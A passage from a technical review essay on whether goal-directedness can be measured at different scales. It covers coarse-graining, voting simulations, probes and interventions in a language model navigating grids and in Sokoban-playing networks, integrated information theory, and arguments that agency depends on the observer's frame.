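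The condition on merging matters because coarse observations can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a thermostat turns its heater on below 19.5°C, and an observer who drops the decimal from the readings finds the heater on half the time at "19". The weather then changes so that each reading from 19.0 to 19.4 becomes four times as common as each reading from 19.5 to 19.9, and the heater is now on 80% of the time at "19". The observer sees a policy that responds to the weather, but the thermostat is still following the same rule. Coarse-graining can therefore produce something that meets the definition of a non-trivial agent even though no part of the system has adapted.

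Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could eventually help show that AI systems meant to check one another, such as two models in a debate, are not pursuing a shared goal. This proposition would not help much if the systems adapted to each other, because it applies only to parts with fixed rules. Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as a first example and call for a fuller theory.

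### Countries as voters and as agents

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first two terms describe the benefits of polluting, which level off, and the last describes the harm from global pollution.

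The coarse model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility function of the same form. If every country chooses its best response to the others, then

q = α/2 − δ × Q,

where α measures how much the country values pollution and δ how strongly it reacts to the world total. The experimenters intervened by lowering the value of a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They first estimated δ for each country, except under the third voting rule below, where they calculated it from the citizens' parameters. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict each country's α from the changes to the citizens, and tested it on another 500.

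They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median vote. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that occur without any intervention, averaged over the possible dictators under random dictatorship. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

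| Voting rule | Baseline error | Country model's error | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the country model captures how interventions affect the outcome under the first two rules but not under the third. The VCG result is mainly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the country model assumes. The median voting result is more informative because the country model was not guaranteed to fit.

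Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that the countries pursue goals. Rearranging the formula gives α = 2(q + δ × Q), so any level of pollution corresponds to some value of α. The neural network takes the changes to all 1,000 citizens as input and can output any α for each country. It could therefore learn to fit even a country that predictably polluted more when its citizens valued pollution less. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model still predicted how the country reacts to changes in other countries.

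The failure under random dictatorship has a similar explanation. After each draw, the country does pursue the dictator's goal. The model does badly because its inputs don't include who won the draw. So the scores seem to measure how predictable the countries are more than how goal-directed they are.

### A shared goal without a collective agent

Agents with the same goal don't always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and share a single utility function. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. Under best response, they can settle on either matching pair, because neither can gain by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the one-agent model isn't a valid abstraction.

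Whether the agents form a collective agent depends on the standard of rationality, and in particular on how each one reasons about the other. Suppose each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Each then chooses 1, expecting the other to follow, and the one-agent model becomes valid, even though the agents' goal, their options and the coarse description are the same as before. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a detailed study of different standards to future work.

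The difference between scales can be large when measured with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Suppose both agents are stuck on 0. Each agent makes the best choice available given the other's, so its MEG for the shared utility is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions. If an observer instead describes the pair as one agent choosing among four combinations, the pair's MEG for the same utility is only 0.04 nats, barely better than chance, compared with 1.39 if both chose 1.

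## What has been found in neurons, features and whole policies of trained networks?

An observer can describe a pair of agents at two scales if someone has already specified both agents and their options, but nobody specifies the parts of a trained neural network in this way. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers then have to work out which parts of the network, if any, are related to a goal. They look at three scales: neurons, features and whole policies.

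The finest scale is the single unit, or neuron. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of earlier neurons. Researchers can record the activation, or set it to another value and see what changes. In convolutional networks, which process images and other grids, neurons are grouped into channels. A channel repeats one calculation at every position, so its activations form a grid that lines up with the input. Studies of small game-playing networks often treat a whole channel as one unit.

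Features, the next scale up, are directions or patterns in a network's activations that stand for something. Researchers can find them by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a label such as "the goal is here" from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear one has layers of its own. To avoid choosing labels in advance, researchers can instead fit a dictionary, a list of directions chosen so that any activation pattern can be approximated by adding up a few of them. The researchers then work out what each direction stands for.

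The coarsest scale is the policy, which researchers study by watching what the network does. Many activation patterns give the same value of a feature, and many lead to the same action, so features and actions both coarse-grain the neurons' activity. But a dictionary can contain more features than the layer has neurons, so the full set of features isn't necessarily a coarser description than the neurons themselves.

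### A language model in a grid world

To study behaviour and features together, Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to navigate square grids 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

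The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The researchers then added a key. When the key was needed to open a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

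This is a problem for anyone who scores the model only on reaching the goal square, because a goal that also values keys might predict its moves better. But the 67.3% is hard to interpret by itself. The control was the same grid without the key, and the reported comparison is how much the paths overlapped. It doesn't show how often the model took that route when there was no key, so part of the 67.3% could reflect a tendency to go that way regardless of the key.

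Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished. They trained probes to label each cell of the grid as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. On 11-by-11 grids, a small non-linear probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. Across grid sizes, the non-linear probe found 72% to 100% of the agent's positions and 83% to 99% of the goals, but was much worse at finding walls. Although it also put agent and goal labels on neighbouring cells, its best single guess for either position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

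They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier predictions to make later ones.

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | 3.16 steps out on average | 2.67 steps out on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
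| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower |

After reasoning, the activations therefore contain less information about the map and more about the next move. The evidence for longer plans is weaker, because a comparison with random guessing doesn't rule out simple shortcuts. Random guessing would predict five moves correctly only 0.1% of the time, but paths in a grid often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the previous one with probability 0.6, a decoder that always guessed five moves to the right would succeed 3.2% of the time without any information about a plan.

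### Does the model act on the decoded map?

A model with a wrong map could pursue its goal perfectly and still make mistakes. Arghal and colleagues therefore calculated the best moves on both the decoded map and the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from poor maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

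But the real grid predicts the model's moves better overall. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the model acted on the map that the probe decodes, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid. That fits their explanation, but more candidates also give every move more chances to count as optimal, just as adding candidate utility functions can never lower the best score for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

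The map and the next move can be read from the model's activations, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses them in the places where the probes read them. To test this, the researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying them into a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying them into every layer at once did change it, but only at the text for the grid or immediately before the answer. The effect immediately before the answer is unsurprising, because the last layer's activations there determine the output.

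### Plans in Sokoban networks

The causal evidence is much better for small networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves do. The network has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move.

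The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that read only the 32 activations at a square did almost as well as probes that also read the neighbouring squares, and both did far better than probes that read the board itself. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions improved during the extra computation, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

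To test whether the network uses these features, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

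| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The features therefore guide behaviour over many moves. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of 25 hand-made levels, so the evidence is less varied than it would be with 200 separately designed levels, but the effect is large.

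In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 channels in another network with the same design and found 59 that store parts of a path. In one of them, for example, a high activation at a square means that the network will push a box there to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

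They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it, leaving room for another route. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to make a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

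### Units against features

Taufeeque and colleagues compared interventions on channels with interventions on probe directions. An intervention succeeded if it made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next move over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
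| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels did better than the probes in both comparisons, although for boxes the difference is small relative to the reported uncertainty of two to three percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which help it predict the move but have no effect when changed. The finer description was therefore the better guide to intervention in this network, though a different way of finding features might have removed the difference.

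These success rates don't measure goal-directedness. The channels with the highest rates encode only the next move, and a network could have such channels without planning. The box-movement channels have a lower rate but are more interesting, because they indicate pushes that are still many moves away.

The network's preference for short routes is a better example of a property that is easier to see in the policy than in the units. During training, the network lost 0.1 points of reward for every step, so an observer who watched it play would find that a utility function with a penalty for each step predicts its behaviour well. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record the length of a plan. The network usually takes the shorter route because it extends every path at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. The researchers exploited this to make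 the network take the longer of two routes. A complete description of the units and weights would still capture the preference, but it lies in how the activations develop over time, and no single channel represents it.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar channels and weights in them. But all of these networks play the same game, and the layout of their channels matches the board, which makes their plans unusually easy to find.

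### Earlier searches for a goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already looked for a goal in a real counterpart of the mouse in the MEG examples. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They could predict its choice in 82.4% of cases from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

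One layer in the middle of the network has 128 channels, and 11 of them had high activations where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

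This is direct evidence that a few units can represent a target that the rest of the network steers towards. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Anyone measuring the policy also needs to choose the target carefully, because neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" predicts what the mouse does in every maze.

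Xu and Rivera's classifier estimates whether a policy came from optimizing a reward or from a random draw, but doesn't locate a goal. In small decision problems with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which the optimized policies did less often. Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of maths problems, and others on only one or ten random tokens per problem. A classifier trained on one set of problems could still distinguish the two groups of copies on another set.

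Xu and Rivera treat the copies trained on few tokens as analogous to agents with sparse rewards, which have to look further ahead. The analogy is doubtful, because predicting one token of a maths solution doesn't require more foresight than predicting all of them. The classifier detects how the model was trained, which doesn't establish whether the model pursues anything. Xu and Rivera describe the result as preliminary.

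### Effective information in a trained network

None of these experiments measures causal strength at different scales. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel came closer in 2020 by measuring effective information (EI) in feedforward networks during training. They set a layer's inputs to random noise and calculated the mutual information between its input and output. They split the result into sensitivity (how well the connections pass on a change) and degeneracy, and found that the layers developed differently.

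Training could change a layer's EI. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, each 0 or 1. If each output copies a different input, EI is 2 bits. If training changes the weights so that both outputs are 1 when either input is 1, and 0 otherwise, three of the four input patterns have the same effect and EI drops to 0.81 bits. Merging those three patterns into one coarse state would raise EI to 1 bit, as in the four-state system.

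Marrow and colleagues compared moments in training, not grains of description, so their results don't show whether a network's features have a higher EI than its neurons. Finding out would require calculating EI for both. Real activations are continuous, so the experimenter has to sort them into bins first, and the number of bins is another choice of grain. Uniform noise is also questionable here, because it produces activation patterns that never occur when the network is in use. Taufeeque and colleagues designed their erasures to avoid this problem.

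Most claims about emergence in language models concern abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, rather than causal emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes this use of the word. On three-digit addition, for example, accuracy was 1% with six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Other researchers found that some of these jumps become gradual when a continuous score replaces a pass-or-fail one, so the choice of score can produce the jump.

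Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a model does a task well and has also formed new coarse-grained internal representations. By that standard, a benchmark score can't establish emergence, because it measures only performance. The path channels in the Sokoban network come closer to meeting the standard, since a small number of them predict and control much of what the network does.

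### How free is the choice of features?

All of this assumes that the features are in the network and not in the probe, and researchers disagree about where in the network to look. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses, which place information in particular neurons, in linear directions that combine many neurons, or in arbitrary non-linear patterns. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction as a common language for this research and covers features spread across many neurons. To apply the theory, researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations so that separate parts of the result represent the variables of an algorithm.

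They then test the map by running the network on one input while setting one of these parts to the value it takes on another input. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network's output matches what the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can align almost any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof needs assumptions that they consider weak, including that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from some activation pattern.

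For example, suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when they differ. Its hidden layer copies the inputs into two neurons. One algorithm for this task stores the first input and compares it with the second, and it matches the neurons directly. Another algorithm calculates V, whether at least one input is 1, and W, whether both are, then outputs 1 if V is true and W is false. No neuron holds V or W, but a flexible map can calculate both from the copied inputs.

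The test might then set V to false and W to true, a combination that never occurs normally. The algorithm outputs 0. To match it, the map only has to translate this combination into one of the many activation patterns for which the network outputs 0. The second algorithm passes because the map is so flexible. A linear map has far less freedom, because the way it reads V and W also determines which activation pattern this combination becomes, and the network might output 1 for that pattern.

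The problem also appears in experiments. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues got over 80% accuracy on a test of equality relations from networks with random weights. They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Randomly initialized models reached 100%, and the smallest trained models also aligned with an algorithm for this task, which they can't do. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the algorithm.

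A separate difficulty is that even if a network does compute something that fits a proposed algorithm, other algorithms may fit it equally well, as both algorithms do in the example with two inputs. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who showed that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network.

Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem, as Sutter and colleagues agree, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. The dilemma for Sutter and colleagues is that non-linear maps may find real features that linear ones miss, yet there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers can't use accuracy to decide, because a more flexible class of maps can only raise the best accuracy.

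This dilemma arises in the grid-world study. With only linear probes, Arghal and colleagues would have missed most of the map. With a non-linear probe, it is less clear how much of the map was already in the activations and how much the probe computed. They compared three sizes of their plan decoder, and the largest wasn't consistently the best, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze itself. Running the map probe on a copy of the model with random weights would be another good check, since that copy would still receive the grid as text but would have learned nothing about mazes.

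The Sokoban results are less vulnerable because the probes were linear and tiny, the channels needed no map, and the interventions changed the agent's behaviour in ways the researchers had specified beforehand. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for a perfect score on the Pythia models became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that the simplest map that works is better evidence of what a network has learned than the best score any map can reach.

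### One measure at three scales

None of these studies applies the same measure of goal-directedness to the units, features and policy of one network. Taufeeque and colleagues come closest, because they test channels and probes in one network and also measure how often it solves its puzzles. But their intervention score measures control over the next move, and the solve rate measures performance.

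MacDermott and colleagues plan to extend MEG by measuring a network's goal-directedness with utility functions that take its hidden states (its internal activations) as input. They expect that this could help an observer find the right variables and could give results that hold up better when the environment changes.

The choice of hidden states would matter a lot. Suppose a mouse makes three left-or-right turns to reach one of eight squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on each square, and the mouse always gets it. One part of its network marks the square with the cheese, and another marks the next turn. The scores below use the definition from MacDermott and colleagues but are not from their work.

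| What the utility function rewards | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Ending on the square that the network marks at the start | ln 8 = 2.08 |
| Ending on the side that matches the turn marked at the start | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Making each turn that the network marks just beforehand | 3 × ln 2 = 2.08 |

The last score is as high as the first, but it shows only that the hidden state encodes the mouse's next turn. This is the old problem of including a system's own actions in the target, because a hidden state that encodes the next action predicts the target almost as well as the action itself. A study would have to exclude such states or read the hidden states well before the moves it predicts.

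Comparing units with features raises another problem. If every feature is a function of the units, the units are a finer target, so their best score can never be lower than that of the features. To make the comparison informative, researchers could choose the utility function on one set of mazes and score it on another. A function of thousands of activations that had only memorized the first set would then score badly on the second.

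The network treated as the agent, the list of actions, the baseline and the mazes would have to stay the same at every scale. Otherwise a difference between the scores could come from a change in the boundary or the baseline. The computation needed for MEG would also limit the size of the network.

Finally, the study would have to include interventions. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that actually occur, so a hidden state that merely accompanies the real goal could score just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system might separate true goals from spurious ones. Edits like those of Mini and colleagues could provide such a test. If a channel carries the goal, the same utility function should still predict where the mouse goes after someone changes that channel.

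A Sokoban network would be a sensible place to start, since it chooses among only four moves, takes little compute to run, and already has labelled channels and working probes. GPT-OSS-20B would be harder because researchers would first have to find an intervention on its map of the grid that changes its next move without replacing the activations in every layer.

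## Is there a privileged scale for goal-directedness, or does the observer choose it?

Researchers who scored the units, features and policy of one Sokoban network would get several numbers for its goal-directedness, and would have to decide whether one of them is the right one. A scale is privileged if it depends on the system alone and not on the observer's interests. Some researchers think the scale at which a measure of causation peaks is privileged. Others hold that several scales are real at once, that no scale is privileged, or that the right scale depends on the question someone asks.

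### The scale with the most causal power

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, chooses one scale by an explicit exclusion rule. Among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the highest integrated information (φs) counts as an entity. A system's φs is roughly how much the whole constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts would do separately. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example with three connected units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a φs of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for a alone and 0.13 for all three, so the pair is the entity.

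The rule also applies to grain. The units of a brain could be regions, neurons or molecules, and its time steps could last minutes or microseconds. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the "winning" grain is the one with the highest φs. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) had already switched from effective information (EI) to integrated information for comparing grains. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for calculating φs when some of a system's units are coarse.

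If the rule is right, nobody has to choose a scale, because the system's causal structure determines it. But somebody has to choose the quantity to maximize, and φs has changed. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system needs alternatives of its own before it can make a difference to itself. An experimenter can set a copying unit to 0 and then to 1 and see that it copies reliably. Left alone, though, a unit in state 1 just stays in state 1 and has no alternative. They therefore revised the measure. For a single two-state unit that keeps its state with probability p, where p is at least 1/2,

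φs = min[ p × log₂(2p), −log₂ p ].

The first term, the only one used in the older version, measures how probable the present state makes the next one. The second measures the extent to which alternatives remain possible.

Suppose a mouse lives in a two-sided cage and each minute stays on the same side with probability p. If we treat its position as a single unit and staying put as its goal, we can compare φs with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). This comparison is not from Mayner and colleagues.

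| Chance of staying | φs, older version | φs, revised version | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The revised φs peaks at 0.744, while MEG keeps rising until the mouse never moves. Mayner and colleagues connect their two terms to two aspects of agency, having alternatives and being able to select one. But they start from the properties of conscious experience. Someone looking for the scale at which a goal is strongest has little reason to maximize a quantity that falls to 0 when pursuit is perfectly reliable.

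The revision also changes which grain has the highest φs. In one of their examples, two units each approximate an AND gate, with a noise level p. Earlier work set p = 0.05 and found that merging the two units into one raised φs. With the revised measure, merging raises φs only if p is between 0.096 and 0.5, so it no longer does at p = 0.05.

In the four-state system, where states 1, 2 and 3 shuffle and state 4 stays put, the higher-scoring description can switch in the same way. The system has no parts to separate, so we can compare only the intrinsic information, without testing whether the whole exceeds its parts. In state 1, the fine description scores 1/3 × log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)] = 0.14 on the older measure, and the two-block description {1,2,3},{4} scores 1. On the revised measure, the fine description still scores 0.14, but the coarse one scores 0 because the system never leaves its block.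 In state 4, the fine description scores 2 and the coarse one 1 on the older measure, and both score 0 on the revised one.

A defender could fairly reply that scientists often correct their measures, and that doing so isn't the same as letting observers choose the scale. But Mayner and colleagues changed φs for conceptual reasons, not because they had discovered anything about the two units. The argument for a privileged scale is therefore only as strong as the argument for the quantity used to identify it.

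Maximizing goal-directedness doesn't pick out a scale. If a mouse tends to go right, an observer can always raise its score by listing more ways of going left, so no list gives the highest score. For example, a mouse that goes right 80% of the time has a MEG of 3.19 when the observer lists one way of going right and 99 ways of going left. Several scales can also tie for the maximum. When each of four states always transitions to itself, the causal primitives (CP) score is 1 for 14 of the 15 partitions.

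### Several real scales

Hoel's newer theory gives each contributing scale a share of the causation instead of selecting a single scale. *Levels* (List, 2019) offers a philosophical account of how several levels could all be real. List defines a possible world at a given level as a full specification of the facts at that level. Lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones, but many lower-level worlds can correspond to the same higher-level world. For instance, many arrangements of molecules give a flask of water the same overall state. A higher-level world therefore omits lower-level detail but is still complete at its own level.

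List connects levels with languages. On his view, anyone who takes the statements of psychology to be literally true or false must accept that there is a fact about which psychological world is actual. Goals could then be real at the level of agents even if they never appear in a description of particles. Sean Carroll applied the same idea to freedom when he introduced List on his podcast, Mindscape. He said that at the level of particles he had no freedom in choosing his guest, but at the level of human agents he did. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (1)* disputes this use of levels.

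List's account removes one objection to coarse goals, that the particles leave no room for them. It doesn't establish that any particular goal exists, because it starts from a language that someone already takes literally. It also allows all 15 partitions of the four-state system as what List calls levels of grain, including {1,2},{3,4}, whose coarse states don't follow their own dynamics. Two levels need not be comparable, since neither {1,2},{3,4} nor {1,2,3},{4} is finer than the other. List interprets levels of grain mainly as ways of representing the world, and *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2023) allows that levels of explanation might not match levels of reality.

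The idea that several scales contribute works better for the target of a goal. In the earlier example with four squares, the side and the exact square each contribute 0.69 nats for a mouse that always chooses the far right square. For a mouse that uses both right squares equally often, only the side contributes. The observer therefore doesn't have to pick one scale, although this division assumes that they have already chosen the four actions and a uniform baseline.

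### The case against a privileged scale

The physiologist Denis Noble argues in *Biophysics and systems biology* (2010) that multilevel systems have no privileged level of causation. In living things, he says, causes run upwards from the genome and downwards from all the other levels, and he adds that the principle might also apply outside biology. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (2019) explains downward causation with differential equations. The equations describe how the lower elements interact, but they have no definite solution without initial and boundary conditions, many of which the higher levels determine. *The principles of systems biology* (2026) makes the lack of a privileged level the main one of its eight principles and derives the others from it.

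The 2019 paper states the principle in two ways. The first, that no level is privileged a priori, is reasonable and compatible with later finding that one level matters more. The second, that there is no empirical justification for privileging any level, is a much stronger claim. In the four-state system, nothing favours {1,2,3},{4} over {1,2},{3,4} in advance. But once we know the transition probabilities, we can see that the first partition predicts its own future and the second doesn't. This shows that some levels are better than others for a given purpose, though it doesn't make {1,2,3},{4} the only good description.

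*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a similar case about agency. It takes an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer can't judge any of these without a further commitment, and the paper calls the four commitments together a reference frame:

- The boundary of a person holding a stick might include the stick or leave it out.
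- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model contains.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to want 20°C, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. The observer therefore needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones.
- A policy that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

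The paper calls these commitments arbitrary, but leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggests that predictive or explanatory power might be one. If such a principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary. Some of the disagreement between frames also comes from using them to answer different questions. For example, a mouse that always follows the rule "go to the cheese" is adaptive in the sense that it turns left when the cheese is on the left, but not in the sense of changing its rule. Both answers are definite, and they don't conflict.

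Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object, in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They don't develop the objection, and frame-dependence doesn't prevent agency from being an objective feature of a system. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but passengers can't change its speed relative to the platform by adopting a different point of view. Likewise, once the actions, observations, target and baseline are fixed, everyone who calculates the mouse's MEG should get the same number.

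Their own proposal doesn't avoid the problem either. They sort systems into three classes: those that react without memory, those that have memory but transform inputs by a fixed rule, and those whose rule changes with experience. Only systems in the third class can be agents. Suppose a mouse remembers where it last found cheese and goes there. Its class depends on how we describe it. The rule changes whenever the cheese moves if we count the mouse's memory as part of the rule, but if we count the memory as part of the mouse's state, the mouse follows one fixed rule, "go where you remember finding cheese". Kagan and colleagues themselves put classical on/off thermostats in the memoryless class but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in the class with memory.

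Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that interpretations based on the intentional stance vary with the kind of agency an observer assumes. They want a theory of the mechanism that starts an action, since predicting behaviour doesn't explain what causes it. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but researchers also have to describe mechanisms at some grain.

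### How finely can anyone specify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard give a general version of the problem of grain. They treat a goal as a list of conditions that the world should meet, and ask how an observer could tell whether a system is pursuing that list or a longer one with another condition added. The same question arises if we replace a condition with a related one, such as replacing "having cheese" with "having a legal right to cheese" or "having cream cheese". They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it.

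An experiment can sometimes show which description of a goal is right. If a mouse has only ever found cheese on a blue plate, "get cheese" and "get cheese on a blue plate" predict the same behaviour. An experimenter can put some cheese on a red plate, and if the mouse treats both plates alike, "get cheese" was the right description. If two conditions can never occur apart, no experiment could separate them, but then the two goals differ only in wording.

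A mouse that has never encountered cream cheese might eat it only when hungry, or its response might depend on where it first finds the cheese. There may then be no answer to whether the mouse's goal included cream cheese all along. That would leave only the finer details of its goal unsettled, and would give no reason to doubt that the mouse was going for the cheese it knew.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so goals aren't directly encoded in the weights. But an observer could probably identify the task by running the network on examples of both, so the result is evidence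 only that goals can be hard to read from weights.

### Dependence, arbitrariness and facts

It is easy to confuse the claims that a score depends on the choice of scale, that this choice is arbitrary, and that there is no fact of the matter.

Even when a score depends on the observer's choice, there can be good reasons to choose one way. The mouse's MEG depends on whether the observer includes the position of the cheese, but an observer who leaves it out will wrongly predict how often the mouse finds the cheese. A choice can also be arbitrary even though there is a fact of the matter. Celsius is no more correct than Fahrenheit, but a room still has a temperature, and anyone can convert one reading into the other. To show that there is no fact of the matter, someone would have to show that equally good descriptions give conflicting answers to the same question and that nothing about the system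 could decide between them.

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing more gaits changes the mouse's MEG | The score depends on the list of actions | Whether some lists are better than others |
| Changing φs changes which grain wins | The winning grain depends on the chosen quantity | Whether one quantity is the right one |
| CP is tied across many partitions | CP alone gives no reason to choose among them | Whether another criterion would break the tie |
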